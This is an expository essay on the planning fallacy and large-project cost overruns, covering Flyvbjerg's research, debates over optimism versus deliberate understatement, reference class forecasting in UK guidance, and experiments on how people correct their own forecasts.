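Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the largest overruns fit a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed pattern in which the number of projects falls by the same proportion each time the cost doubles. This makes it less safe to budget for the average overrun plus a margin for bad luck, which would nearly always be enough if overruns followed a bell curve. Among solar, wind, pipeline and power line projects, about 16 of every 100 that reach some large multiple of their estimate go on to reach twice that multiple, compared with about 51 of every 100 among the other 19 types.

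In this second group, projects become about half as common each time the ratio of final cost to estimate doubles. Those that cost 8 to 16 times their estimates therefore add about as much to the average as those that cost 2 to 4 times. The average depends on how far the tail extends, and in the fitted curve it is infinite. Real costs are finite, but one new disaster can noticeably raise the average calculated so far. The average overrun recorded in this group is 54%. A planner who set aside that much would have more than most projects need but far too little for the worst ones, so planners also have to ask whether they could survive a very large overrun.

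The contrast between the groups is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the four types in the first group after seeing that they had the smallest average overruns. IT projects also make up just over half of the second group. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) suggests that IT overruns have a heavy tail because the parts of a computer system depend on one another. If one faulty part can disrupt many others, a project can go disastrously wrong even if nobody lied or was especially optimistic.

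### Three explanations and what they predict

Forecasters may believe estimates that are too low. They may also understate costs deliberately to win approval (strategic misrepresentation). A third possibility is that their estimates are right on average across all proposals, but funders tend to choose the projects that look cheaper than they are. Taken alone, each explanation leads to different predictions.

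| | Honest optimism | Deliberate understatement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost that forecasters privately expect | The published cost | More than the published cost | The published cost |
| Estimates for rejected projects | Too low | Too low | Too high on average |
| Effect of more competition for funds | Little change | Larger overruns | Larger overruns |
| Effect of penalties for low estimates | Little change | Smaller overruns | Little change |

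Estimates alone rarely show whether proposers are deceiving themselves or their funders. In 1994 the World Bank coined the term "EGAP-principle" for costing a project as if everything goes according to plan. An optimist and a liar could both produce such an estimate. The small overruns on solar farms don't help much either, because if builders know what panels cost, there is little room for wishful thinking, lying or random error.

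### Whether forecasters should have learned

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, argued that forecasters deliberately understate costs. Of the 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects they examined, 86% cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. They rejected honest technical error as the explanation because random mistakes should make estimates too high about as often as too low. They also rejected optimism, because overruns hadn't shrunk in 70 years and forecasters would surely have learned from their mistakes by then. They thought forecasters had instead learned that low estimates are rewarded.

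But people often don't learn from this kind of mistake, just as the academic and the football fans didn't. In a 2003 debate with Flyvbjerg on this point, Kahneman and Lovallo replied that one can't assume experts learn from their own and other people's errors.

Large projects also take years, so the people who estimated the cost may have left by the time the project opens. Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2026) argue in *Do projects learn across space and time?* that this is why the Olympics haven't improved. Between 1960 and 2024, the Games went over budget by 159% on average, with no lasting reduction. Each Games has a new committee in a new city, which disbands afterwards. When traffic problems disrupted the 1996 Games in Atlanta, the mayor of Barcelona recalled four painful days in his own city in 1992. In 2016, athletes in Rio were stranded for hours. A new committee can repeat an old mistake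 without anyone lying, so the lack of improvement is only weak evidence of deceit.

Olympic bidders do have a reason to lie, though, and promises of restraint haven't prevented overruns. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) puts the cost overrun for Paris at 115% and reports that the Games are the only type of project never to have come in on budget.

### What forecasters admit

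The best evidence of deliberate understatement comes from people who have admitted it. Martin Wachs, who studied transport planning, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. Many told him they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted a project to start. Some forecasters said they kept estimates low for the public's benefit, because contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that a project with an understated cost can displace a better one, so low estimates may waste more money than they save.

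Flyvbjerg also reports that a senior consultant asked an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The architect Jean Nouvel has said that in three out of four cases the initial budget for a French public building has no technical basis and is simply the sum politicians could accept. In South Carolina, executives pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about the cost and completion date of two nuclear reactors.

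These cases show that some proposers lie, but not how many do. Wachs conceded that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues wrote in 2002 that they hadn't given final proof. They called for a large survey of forecasters. Such a survey would be hard to interpret, because liars have good reason to deny lying and some honest forecasters may later persuade themselves they knew the real cost all along.

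After their debate, Kahneman and Flyvbjerg met to compare their views, and Flyvbjerg arranged for Kahneman to interview officials who planned infrastructure around New York. They came to agree that both optimism and deception matter. They expect optimism to dominate when little is at stake, as in most laboratory experiments, and deception to dominate when a minister or chief executive must have a particular project, though optimism is still present then.

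The difference between roads and rail fits this view. American states receive most of their highway money by formula, while rail lines more often have to compete for grants or win a public vote. Rail forecasts also have larger errors in both costs and benefits. But more competition also makes it more likely that the chosen projects are those with overoptimistic forecasts, even if the errors are honest, and passenger numbers on a new railway may be harder to predict.

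### Whether selection is enough

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied to Flyvbjerg that honest mistakes should balance out across all proposals, but not across the projects that get built. Funders who favour projects that look cheap will tend to pick ones whose costs were underestimated, as the family extending its house did when choosing a builder.

To see how large this effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones, added random errors, and chose the 100 projects with the highest ratio of estimated benefits to estimated costs. The chosen projects overran by about 15% on average when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and by about 30% when it was 50%. Average overruns in 21 studies of real projects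 ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection could produce overruns of a realistic size without any optimism or lying.

Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since deception may still be common. Flyvbjerg and Bester later accepted that selection might affect their own data, and noted that its effect is difficult to measure because a project that never happened has no final cost.

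Selection explains the largest overruns less well. Suppose five cities bid for each Olympics, the true cost is the same in all of them, and the city with the lowest estimate always wins. Suppose also that the average overrun would be zero if every city held the Games. For the winners to overrun by 157% on average, more than half of all the estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of two or more. In practice, the choice depends on many things besides cost, so the errors would have to be even larger.

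Eliasson and Fosgerau predict that, among the projects that get built, those that turn out worst should be the most overrated. But promoters of weak projects also have the most to hide, so deception could produce the same pattern. A more informative test would have independent engineers estimate the cost of both accepted and rejected projects. If the original estimates were lower than the engineers' for both groups, the forecasters were probably biased or lying. If they were lower for the accepted projects but higher for the rejected ones, selection would be the more likely cause.

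In the Swedish simulations, the chosen projects were still much better than projects picked at random, even when the errors were large. This may hold less well for projects with heavy-tailed overruns, because a project estimated at a tenth of its real cost would rank near the top.

### Disputes over the data

In 2018 the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the 2002 study, calling its findings myths and "fake news". They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and that researchers should measure from the later estimate in the building contract. They also said the 258 projects weren't representative, and objected to the widely repeated claim that nine out of ten transport projects overrun.

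Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, replied that the right starting point for measuring overruns depends on the question. The contract estimate is suitable for judging a builder, but only the earlier estimate can show whether decision makers knew what they were agreeing to. They agreed that the sample wasn't representative, but argued that it probably understates overruns because well-run projects keep better records. They added that in an earlier study by Love, 95% of 58 Australian projects had overrun, even measured from the contract.

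The argument about well-run projects is plausible, but badly run projects may attract more auditors, whose reports supply some of the data. The results also depend somewhat on the sample. The average overrun for roads was 20% in the 2002 study, 24% in the 2021 study and 15% in the 2026 study. For rail it was 45%, 40% and 39%. So there is strong evidence that costs exceed estimates on average, but the size of the overrun is less certain, and "nine out of ten" doesn't apply to large projects in general.

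The critics also dispute the psychological explanation. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods, and that its supporters are too eager to use it to explain almost everything about projects. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* gives three ordinary causes of overruns, which are changes in design, additions to the project and rising prices. A project with a large overrun almost always differs from the one originally costed. The Los Angeles Blue Line cost more partly because the city added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences.

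Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that promoters often leave such items out at first and add them one at a time, a practice known as "salami tactics". Forecasters know that some changes will come, even if they can't tell which. The head of a company building a high-speed railway told Flyvbjerg and Bester that delays, difficult ground and inflation had caused its overrun. They answered that the root cause was optimism about all three, unless the company had lied.

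This seems reasonable for inflation and ground conditions, but not as a general rule. A city that decides halfway through to pay for safer crossings may be getting good value, and the first estimate may have been right for the line as originally designed. To tell a forecasting error from a change of mind, researchers would need to know why each design changed.

### Whether ignorance helps

The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in 1967 that underestimating difficulties could be useful. He thought people also underestimate how creative they will be once they run into trouble. If they saw the difficulties in advance, they would turn down projects that they would have found a way to complete. Hirschman called what hides the difficulties the Hiding Hand, and based the idea on 11 large projects.

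Flyvbjerg and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tested this in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015). They reasoned that if Hirschman was right about typical projects, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs do. Instead, benefits fell short of forecasts on average for every type of project they examined. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that extra benefits did not make up for extra costs in 80% of projects. The exceptions included the Great Belt bridge in Denmark, which cost 45% more than forecast but delivered 90% more benefits.

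Several critics objected. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) agreed that the Hiding Hand exists but denied that it is typical. The test mostly measures benefits by how many people use a project in its first year, which is a weakness because creative solutions may take longer to produce benefits. Flyvbjerg and Bester answer that projects with a poor first year tend to stay below forecast. Passenger numbers for the Channel Tunnel, for example, hadn't reached the original forecast after 20 years.

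The test also can't show that these projects were mistakes. Suppose forecasters expect a rail line's benefits to be three times its costs. With the average rail errors in the 2021 data (a 40% cost overrun and a 34% shortfall in passengers), its benefits would still be about 1.4 times its costs. If an accurate forecast would have put the funders off, their ignorance helped get a worthwhile line built. But the same errors would get a line approved on a forecast of benefits 1.5 times its costs when the actual benefits would be only 0.7 times its costs.

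### When one party proposes and another approves

A proposer who only needs approval has a reason to look for what the funding board fails to ask about, such as ground conditions. Kahneman pointed out that funders rarely abandon a half-built project just because it is over budget, so the proposer risks little once work has begun.

If Nouvel is right that budgets reflect what politicians will accept, proposers are deliberately searching for errors in their funders' judgement. Their estimates should then cluster just below the sums that approvers are known to allow, and move when those limits move. Neither honest optimism nor random error would produce that pattern.

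A search like this can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a transport agency keeps rehiring whichever consultant's forecasts get projects approved. The most hopeful consultant will get the most work, and the agency will submit estimates that suit the board's weaknesses, even if everyone involved believes the numbers. Asking forecasters whether they were honest would therefore not settle whether their organisation was exploiting its funders.

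When the academic plans her weekend's work on Friday, she both proposes the plan and approves it. Unlike a railway promoter, she has to live with the result. She can avoid thinking about a fact, but she can't hide it from herself as easily as a promoter can hide it from a board. If the plan goes badly, she can also abandon it more easily than a city can abandon a half-built tunnel.

But she feels the relief of having a plan before she bears the consequences. If her thinking responds mainly to the relief, then on Friday she is in much the same position as a promoter, and on Sunday she is in the taxpayer's position. She might even commit herself as a promoter does, by promising a colleague on Friday night that the application will be ready on Monday.

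The data on large projects can't show that people exploit their own judgement when they evaluate their own plans. They make it plausible that a generator will exploit an evaluator when it needs only approval, but that condition is only partly met when one person plays both roles. The size of people's errors doesn't require this explanation either, since the thesis students were badly late with no funder to persuade.

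## Correcting forecasts with the record of similar projects

A funding board can check a promoter's cost forecast for a railway against what similar railways cost. The academic could look back at her past weekends in the same way. When Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy, they also proposed a way to correct forecasts with such records, and some governments now require a version of it for public projects.

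### The five steps

Kahneman and Tversky had in mind an analyst questioning an expert, but people can also question themselves. Suppose a family wants to know how long its loft conversion will take.

1. The family chooses a reference class, such as loft conversions in similar houses nearby.
2. It finds out how long those conversions took. The average was 20 weeks, and 90% of them took between 10 and 30.
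3. It makes an intuitive estimate of 10 weeks from what it knows about its own loft and builder.
4. It judges how well estimates of this kind predict what happens. The measure is the correlation between estimates and outcomes, which it puts at 0.4.
5. It moves its estimate towards the class average, keeping only 0.4 of the distance between them.

corrected forecast = 20 + 0.4 × (10 − 20) = 16 weeks

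The family should forecast 20 weeks if such estimates had nothing to do with outcomes, and stay at 10 if they predicted outcomes perfectly. The rule has the same form as Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse.

The fourth step is probably the hardest, because few people keep a record of their estimates. Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the forecaster could correctly say which of two cases will come out higher. Someone who is right 70% of the time gets a score of 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, which they offer as a crude substitute for the correlation. The two can differ considerably. If estimates and outcomes are normally distributed, being right 70% of the time implies a correlation of about 0.59, which would make the family's forecast 14 weeks. Kahneman and Tversky also warn that people tend to overestimate how predictable things are, partly because they remember the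 times when a strong first impression turned out to be right. If the family had put the correlation at 0.8, its corrected forecast would have been only 12 weeks.

The family should also give a wide range. Under standard statistical assumptions, a correlation of 0.4 makes the range for one case √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92, times as wide as the range for the class. The family can therefore be 90% sure only that the work will take between about 7 and 25 weeks. Kahneman and Tversky report that many of their students were surprised that the range narrows so little.

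Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that this procedure will almost never predict an exceptional success, and that an expert might object to it for this reason. They reply that a fallible forecaster can't identify a few exceptional cases without also mistaking many ordinary ones for exceptional.

### What the five steps leave uncorrected

The procedure is meant for estimates that are too extreme. It moves each estimate part of the way towards the average, which works well if the guesses that are too low and too high balance out. But in the planning fallacy most people guess too low.

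Suppose the families in the reference class expected their conversions to take 12 weeks on average, but they took 20. An estimate of 10 weeks is then only 2 weeks more optimistic than the average estimate. If estimates and outcomes vary by similar amounts and their correlation is 0.4, the best forecast is 20 + 0.4 × (10 − 12) = 19.2 weeks, and the five steps have removed only part of the error.

The thesis students' forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, so the five steps would raise their average forecast from 33.9 days to only 38.9, well short of the 55.5 they took. To remove the rest of the error, a planner needs to know how long people expected past projects to take as well as how long they took.

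Kahneman and Tversky suggest a check for another purpose that could also reveal some of this optimism. The family asks itself what share of lofts look easier to convert than its own, and what share took less time than it expects to need. If it thinks that 30% look easier but finds that only 5% took less than its estimate of 10 weeks, the estimate is too hopeful even if its loft is as easy to convert as it thinks.

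### Adding a percentage to the cost of public works

Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking by what percentage a project will exceed its budget, which also makes very different projects easier to compare. Governments apply this idea to public works through a method called reference class forecasting. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes how he and the consultancy Cowi developed the method for British transport projects.

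Completed projects were sorted by how far each had exceeded its cost estimate. Among 172 roads, for example, 80% had overrun by 32% or less. If a new road is like those roads, adding 32% to its estimate should leave a 20% risk of going over budget. An estimate of £100 million would then become a budget of £132 million. Funders who will accept more risk can add less.

| Type of project | Added for a 50% risk of overrun | Added for a 20% risk of overrun |
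|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

To reduce the risk of a cost overrun to 10%, a funder would have to add 45% to the estimated cost of a road and 68% to that of a railway. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives an addition of 104% for dams, even to reduce the risk to 20%.

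Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% figure only for funders who will accept a high risk, or who pay for many projects and can cover overruns on some with savings on others. Those savings may not be enough when a few projects go far over budget. If nine out of ten roads with equal budgets come in on budget and the tenth costs three times its estimate, the median overrun is zero but the funder spends 20% more than planned. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, therefore recommend using the average overrun when weighing a project's costs against its benefits.

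*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes reference class forecasting as moving the promoter's best guess towards the class average and widening the range around it, as in the five steps. The percentage method instead starts from past gaps between estimates and outcomes, so it corrects the general optimism that the five steps leave in. But it keeps the relative differences between estimates, even when they come from mistakes. If one road has an estimate of £50 million and another £100 million, both go up by 32%, and the first still looks half as expensive, even if its estimate is low only because someone forgot the drainage.

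### How governments use it

In 2003 the UK Treasury revised the *Green Book*, its guidance on judging proposals for public spending, to tell officials to adjust for optimism using data from past projects. The Department for Transport published Flyvbjerg and Cowi's percentages in 2004, and from then on local authorities had to apply them when asking for money for transport projects. The American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) applies the method to roads in Hong Kong.

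Flyvbjerg reports that the first practical use was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for risk and optimism. Using the new percentages, Arup calculated that the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup added that these figures were probably too low because the plans were at an early stage. The tram that opened in 2014, on a somewhat different route, cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The correction was in the right direction but far too small, though we can't tell from a single project whether the percentages were right on average.

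Later guidance allows for how far planning has got. In the May 2024 edition of its guidance on costs, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), the recommended additions were:

| Type of project | First outline | Detailed outline | Final case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 55% | 32% | 28% |
| Stations and terminals | 70% | 48% | 44% |
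| Computer systems | 69% | 50% | 42% |

Promoters can argue for a different percentage if they have evidence, but the department decides which one to use when it makes funding decisions.

The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) still requires these adjustments. Officials must raise estimated costs and durations and lower estimated benefits, preferably by the average error in their own organisation's past forecasts. If they have no such data, they can use the generic percentages in the *Green Book supplementary guidance*. As planners identify particular risks and pay to prevent them, they reduce the general adjustment in proportion.

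### Whether the corrected forecasts are more accurate

Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure for correcting forecasts. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg recounts, students starting college expected, on average, to do better than 84% of the others in their major. When researchers first asked another group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, this group's average expectation was 20% lower. This suggests that a relevant outside fact can reduce optimism, but the researchers compared the two groups' expectations with each other, not with the students' actual results.

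The Department for Transport cites several studies of real projects. Bayram and Al-Jabouri (2016) examined 420 building projects in Turkey and found that reference class forecasting improved cost forecasts and was the most accurate method early in a project. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared methods on 56 projects and found that reference class forecasting did better than both simulating the many ways a project might go and regularly reviewing its progress. Awojobi and Jenkins (2016) concluded that the method can reduce errors in forecasts for hydroelectric dams.

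These results all favour the method, but such tests can easily overstate its accuracy. If a forecaster calculates the average overrun for a set of projects and adds it to the estimates for those same projects, the average error is automatically zero. A fair test has to apply the average overrun to projects that were not used to calculate it.

De Reyck and colleagues asked for such a test when they reviewed *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, the research behind the British percentages, which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects did for the department. They thought the analysis was rigorous and the method the best available for early-stage projects, but they couldn't repeat the calculations because the data were confidential. Only 423 of the 7,043 projects (6%) were British. Most of the projects seemed to be large, so the percentages may not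 suit small ones. For example, the research included a new railway only if its estimated cost was above £7 million, while 90% of the projects in a dataset from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railways, had smaller budgets.

The percentages have also changed a great deal. Before this research, the department added 200% to the first estimate for a computer system. Afterwards it added 69%, and De Reyck and colleagues suspected that the higher figure had never been accurate. For roads at the final stage, the department had added 3%, but the new research found an average overrun of 22%. Much of that difference may arise because, under the old guidance, officials often added the percentage to estimates that already included an allowance for known risks.

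De Reyck and colleagues also wanted the forecasts made since 2004 to be compared with what the projects cost. If the forecasts were accurate, about one in five projects given enough money for an 80% chance of staying within budget should have exceeded it. If half did, the reference classes understated overruns, and if hardly any did, funders were setting aside too much. The method seems likely to beat unadjusted estimates on average, but without this comparison we can't say by how much.

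### Choosing the class

Every project belongs to many classes. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher could compare a new book with other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. There are plenty of hardback novels, but most have little in common with the new book. Kahneman and Tversky suggest that books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

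The choice of category can change the budget considerably. A £300 million metro line that runs mostly underground could count as a railway or as a tunnel. Under the 2004 percentages for a 50% chance of overrun, it would need a budget of £420 million as a railway but only £369 million as a tunnel. Planners who want the line built have a reason to call it a tunnel. The department tries to prevent this by telling promoters to split a mixed project into parts and apply the right percentage to each.

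Planners can make the same mistake without meaning to cheat. Suppose the family considers five plausible classes, and the average duration it calculates for each has a random error with a standard deviation of four weeks. If the true averages are equal and the errors are independent, choosing the class with the shortest calculated average makes the forecast 4.7 weeks too short on average. This is the optimizer's curse applied to records rather than plans, and correlated errors would again make the bias smaller.

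Narrow classes also leave little data. The Oxford Global Projects team thought 20 to 30 past projects were enough, but De Reyck and colleagues wanted better evidence for this. Suppose a funder has records of 20 similar projects and sets a budget that would have covered 16 of them. The real chance of exceeding that budget could easily be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

Officials can limit promoters' freedom to choose a reference class by defining the classes in advance. In 2004 the Department for Transport grouped types of project whose risk of overrun it could treat as statistically similar, so a promoter couldn't create a special class for well-managed roads. But De Reyck and colleagues warn that tests on small samples can miss real differences between types.

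Even when officials set the reference class, planners can argue that their project is safer than the others in it. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that this can bring optimism back into the forecast unless objective evidence supports the claim. But refusing all such adjustments would ignore differences between projects. In the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), an expert panel argues that allowances for optimism are of little value unless they reflect the details of each project, such as its geology and the permissions it needs.

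Kahneman and Tversky's fourth step suggests how to balance these concerns. A detail should change the forecast only as much as similar details have helped to predict past outcomes. If tunnels through surveyed rock have overrun by 20% and tunnels through unsurveyed rock by 60%, a planner with a survey has good reason to use the lower figure. Feeling that the team is unusually capable is not a good reason to lower the forecast, unless more confident teams have had smaller overruns in the past.

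### Projects without a close precedent

Flyvbjerg argues that when planners say their project has no precedent, it is usually new only to them. A city building its first metro has no experience of its own, but many other cities have built metros with the same technology. He thinks these planners have the most to gain from the outside view, because optimism and deception are likely to be worst when an organisation tries something for the first time.

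When a project is new, planners may have to use a broader class of cases. Kahneman and Tversky considered how someone in 1977 might forecast England's share of the world market in personalised urban transport systems in 2000. That market had no record, but the forecaster could look at England's share of the markets for various existing technologies, allow for the trend in England's position in world trade, and then ask how transport was likely to differ. Similarly, someone planning the first power station of a new type could look at how far other first attempts at complex machines went over budget.

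The broader the class, the less obvious it is that the new case belongs in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2008 that the outside view works best when the new case has the same sort of causes as the old ones. A student's next essay meets that condition. Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson, who wanted to forecast the effects of advanced AI from earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those that followed farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought the causes were too different for the comparison to be much use.

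In 2021 Kokotajlo complained that people had started to use "outside view" for many other kinds of reasoning, including loose analogies, extending a trend and deferring to experts. Any of these might be sensible, but evidence that records of similar projects improve forecasts isn't evidence that these other methods do. He recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

This is a fair criticism of how people use the term, but not of the five-step procedure, which requires a list of cases with known outcomes. An investor who compares a new company to early Amazon is using one case, chosen because it succeeded. A reference class would also include the other companies that looked like Amazon at the time, most of which are now forgotten.

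### Padding and gaming

Reference class forecasting can encourage waste, because contractors tend to spend whatever money is available. Suppose a road that would have cost £115 million gets a budget of £132 million, and the builders spend it all. The larger overrun then enters the record, so forecasters add more to the next road's budget. Flyvbjerg recognises this danger and recommends tight contracts and strict cost control.

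Under another *Green Book* remedy, the government typically doesn't give the project the extra money. It counts the full cost when deciding whether to approve the project, and uses the allowance to estimate the reserves it may need. This should make it harder for contractors to spend the reserve just because it exists. But according to a 2013 study cited by the Department for Transport, project teams ask for excessive allowances when reserves are hard to get.

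Promoters can also defeat the percentage by lowering the estimate it applies to. If they think a board will accept £100 million and know that officials will add 32%, they can submit an estimate of £76 million. An honest promoter who has already allowed for the usual overrun and submits £115 million ends up with an estimate of £152 million. As more promoters game the method, the case for the percentage gets stronger, and it penalises honest promoters more.

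Flyvbjerg argues that reference class forecasting bypasses deception because it uses the actual outcomes of past projects. This is only partly true of the percentage method, which applies past overruns to the promoter's own estimate. Forecasting from the cost per mile of completed railways would depend less on that estimate. Flyvbjerg accepts that promoters who benefit from low estimates have no interest in better forecasts. He recommends independent reviews and penalties, including criminal ones for people who consistently mislead.

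### How much a persuasive plan can still change the forecast

In the five-step version, the evaluator has evidence that didn't come from the generator. The generator still supplies the intuitive estimate, but the evaluator weights it by how well such estimates have predicted outcomes. Suppose the family thinks of a schedule that makes the conversion look five weeks quicker but doesn't save any time. If the correlation between intuitive estimates and outcomes is 0.4, the family's forecast falls by only two weeks. A generator would therefore gain less from finding plans that fool the family.

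The percentage method gives no such protection. If a promoter cuts £10 million from the estimate for a road, the adjusted cost falls by £13.2 million. The method corrects for past levels of optimism or deception, but it amplifies any further underestimation.

Both versions also let the planner exploit something new, the choice of class. On Friday the academic could compare this weekend with all her earlier ones, only with those when her in-laws weren't visiting, or only with those before a grant deadline. If she searches until she finds a class that makes her timetable seem reasonable, the record is no longer independent of the plan. She might even learn to describe her plans in ways that suggest favourable comparisons.

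She could avoid much of this by choosing the class before she has a plan to defend, or by asking a colleague who hasn't seen her timetable to choose it. For example, she could decide in January that each Friday's forecast will be the average number of jobs she finished on the last ten weekends. A convincing timetable would then not change the forecast.

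## What people do to check their own plans, and how well it works

If the academic decides in January how she will forecast every weekend, she protects herself from being swayed by whatever seems convincing on a given Friday. Turner expects reflective people to take precautions like this because they don't want to fool themselves. If he is right, people who know they tend to run late should allow for it in their next forecast, at least when someone has just reminded them.

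People don't seem to use what they know about their own past forecasts when they make new ones. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked 186 students how their projects usually turn out compared with their forecasts. On average, they said they finish 36% of projects later than predicted and 25% earlier. Students who answered this just before forecasting when they would finish a current project predicted 12.1 days, and those who answered it just afterwards predicted 11.7, a difference small enough to be chance. Students who said they usually ran late didn't forecast later dates than the rest, and neither did the 44 who had already heard of the planning fallacy. In a second study, Friesdorf gave some students an article explaining the planning fallacy, and again found that awareness of the bias didn't make forecasts less optimistic.

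Studying the bias may not prevent it either. In the acknowledgements, Friesdorf thanks Buehler, who supervised the research, for tolerating a long series of unrealistically optimistic completion dates.

But these students didn't think they had much to correct. Someone who is late only slightly more often than early could reasonably leave the forecast alone, and Friesdorf suggests this may be why the reminder had no effect. It would count more against Turner's claim if people ignored a plainly bad record or needed a lot of help to use it.

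### Less biased but no more accurate

A technique can make forecasts more pessimistic without making them more accurate. Suppose half of a class finishes an essay in five days and half in nine, and everyone forecasts five. The forecasts are two days too early on average. If everyone forecast seven days instead, the forecasts would be right on average, but every student would be wrong by two days, so the average size of the error would still be two days.

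The results were similar for the thesis students. On average, their worst-case dates were much less overoptimistic than their best guesses. But the worst-case dates missed the actual dates by an average of 23.2 days, and the best guesses by 22.6. The worst-case dates were also no better at showing who would finish first.

Removing the bias is still useful to someone who adds up many forecasts, such as a publisher planning a year's list, even if it doesn't help anyone choose between plans.

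### Connecting the record to the task

In their fourth study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students would forecast more realistically if they first thought about their past work. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, due in either one week or two, and the computer recorded when each student finished.

One group just made a forecast. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and the researchers asked them to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this assignment if they finished as far ahead of the deadline as usual, and described a plausible way this could happen.

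| | Forecast only | Recalled past work | Connected past work to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (days) | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Average actual time (days) | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of error (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the forecast time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Correlation of forecast and result | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Recalling past work made no difference. Students wrote down that they typically finish about a day before the deadline, and minutes later forecast that they would finish much earlier. Asking students to connect their past work to the present task removed the bias, but the errors were just as large, and the higher correlation between forecast and actual times could be chance. All three groups finished at about the same time, so the questions affected only the students' forecasts.

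It isn't clear how the two extra questions worked. If students had used their record as a guide, those with worse records should have forecast later dates, but Buehler and colleagues found no clear relationship between records and forecasts. Only about one in eight students in the third group mentioned past experience when they wrote down their thoughts. The students may just have taken the questions as a sign to be more cautious. They didn't simply copy their usual finishing time, though. That would have made their forecasts roughly two days too late on average, because they finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did.

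Friesdorf then tried something closer to reference class forecasting, in four experiments with 1,425 people. Participants recalled several similar projects and when they had finished each one. In most versions, they compared the finish time with their own original forecast rather than the deadline. This seems to reveal optimism more directly, since someone can meet every deadline and still always finish later than they expected. Comparing with forecasts worked better than comparing with deadlines in one experiment, but not when Friesdorf repeated the comparison.

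The procedure made forecasts less optimistic in three of the four experiments. In the last one, people who used it expected to finish 0.6 days before their deadline, compared with 1.8 days for people who simply made a forecast. Friesdorf later obtained finishing times from 273 participants. Those who hadn't used the procedure finished 0.4 days later than forecast, and those who had used it finished 0.4 days earlier. The procedure therefore made slightly optimistic forecasts slightly pessimistic. It didn't change when people finished or make the forecasts better at predicting who would finish first.

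The same experiment suggests that people's memories of their own record can be unreliable. People who described their record before making their final forecast remembered finishing, on average, half a day later than they had predicted. Those who described it afterwards remembered finishing slightly earlier than predicted. The second group may have adjusted their memories to fit the forecast they had just made, or the first group may have remembered more delays because they knew the purpose of the exercise. Either way, the academic should write down each forecast when she makes it rather than rely on her memory on a later Friday.

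This technique takes a lot of effort. An overview from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology suggests that it may suit large projects, such as building a subway, better than small tasks, such as making a sandwich.

### Breaking the task into parts

Another approach is to improve the plan by listing the parts of the task, without looking at past experience. Psychologists call this unpacking. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans argued in 2004 that people underestimate how long a task will take because they don't think of all its parts. In one of their experiments, which Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas describe in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, people forecast how long their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer forecasts.

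Estimating each part of a task separately has a related effect. In three experiments, the times people gave for the parts added up to more than the time they gave for the whole. Rounding each part up to a convenient number probably doesn't explain this, because the effect also appeared when people answered by marking a line.

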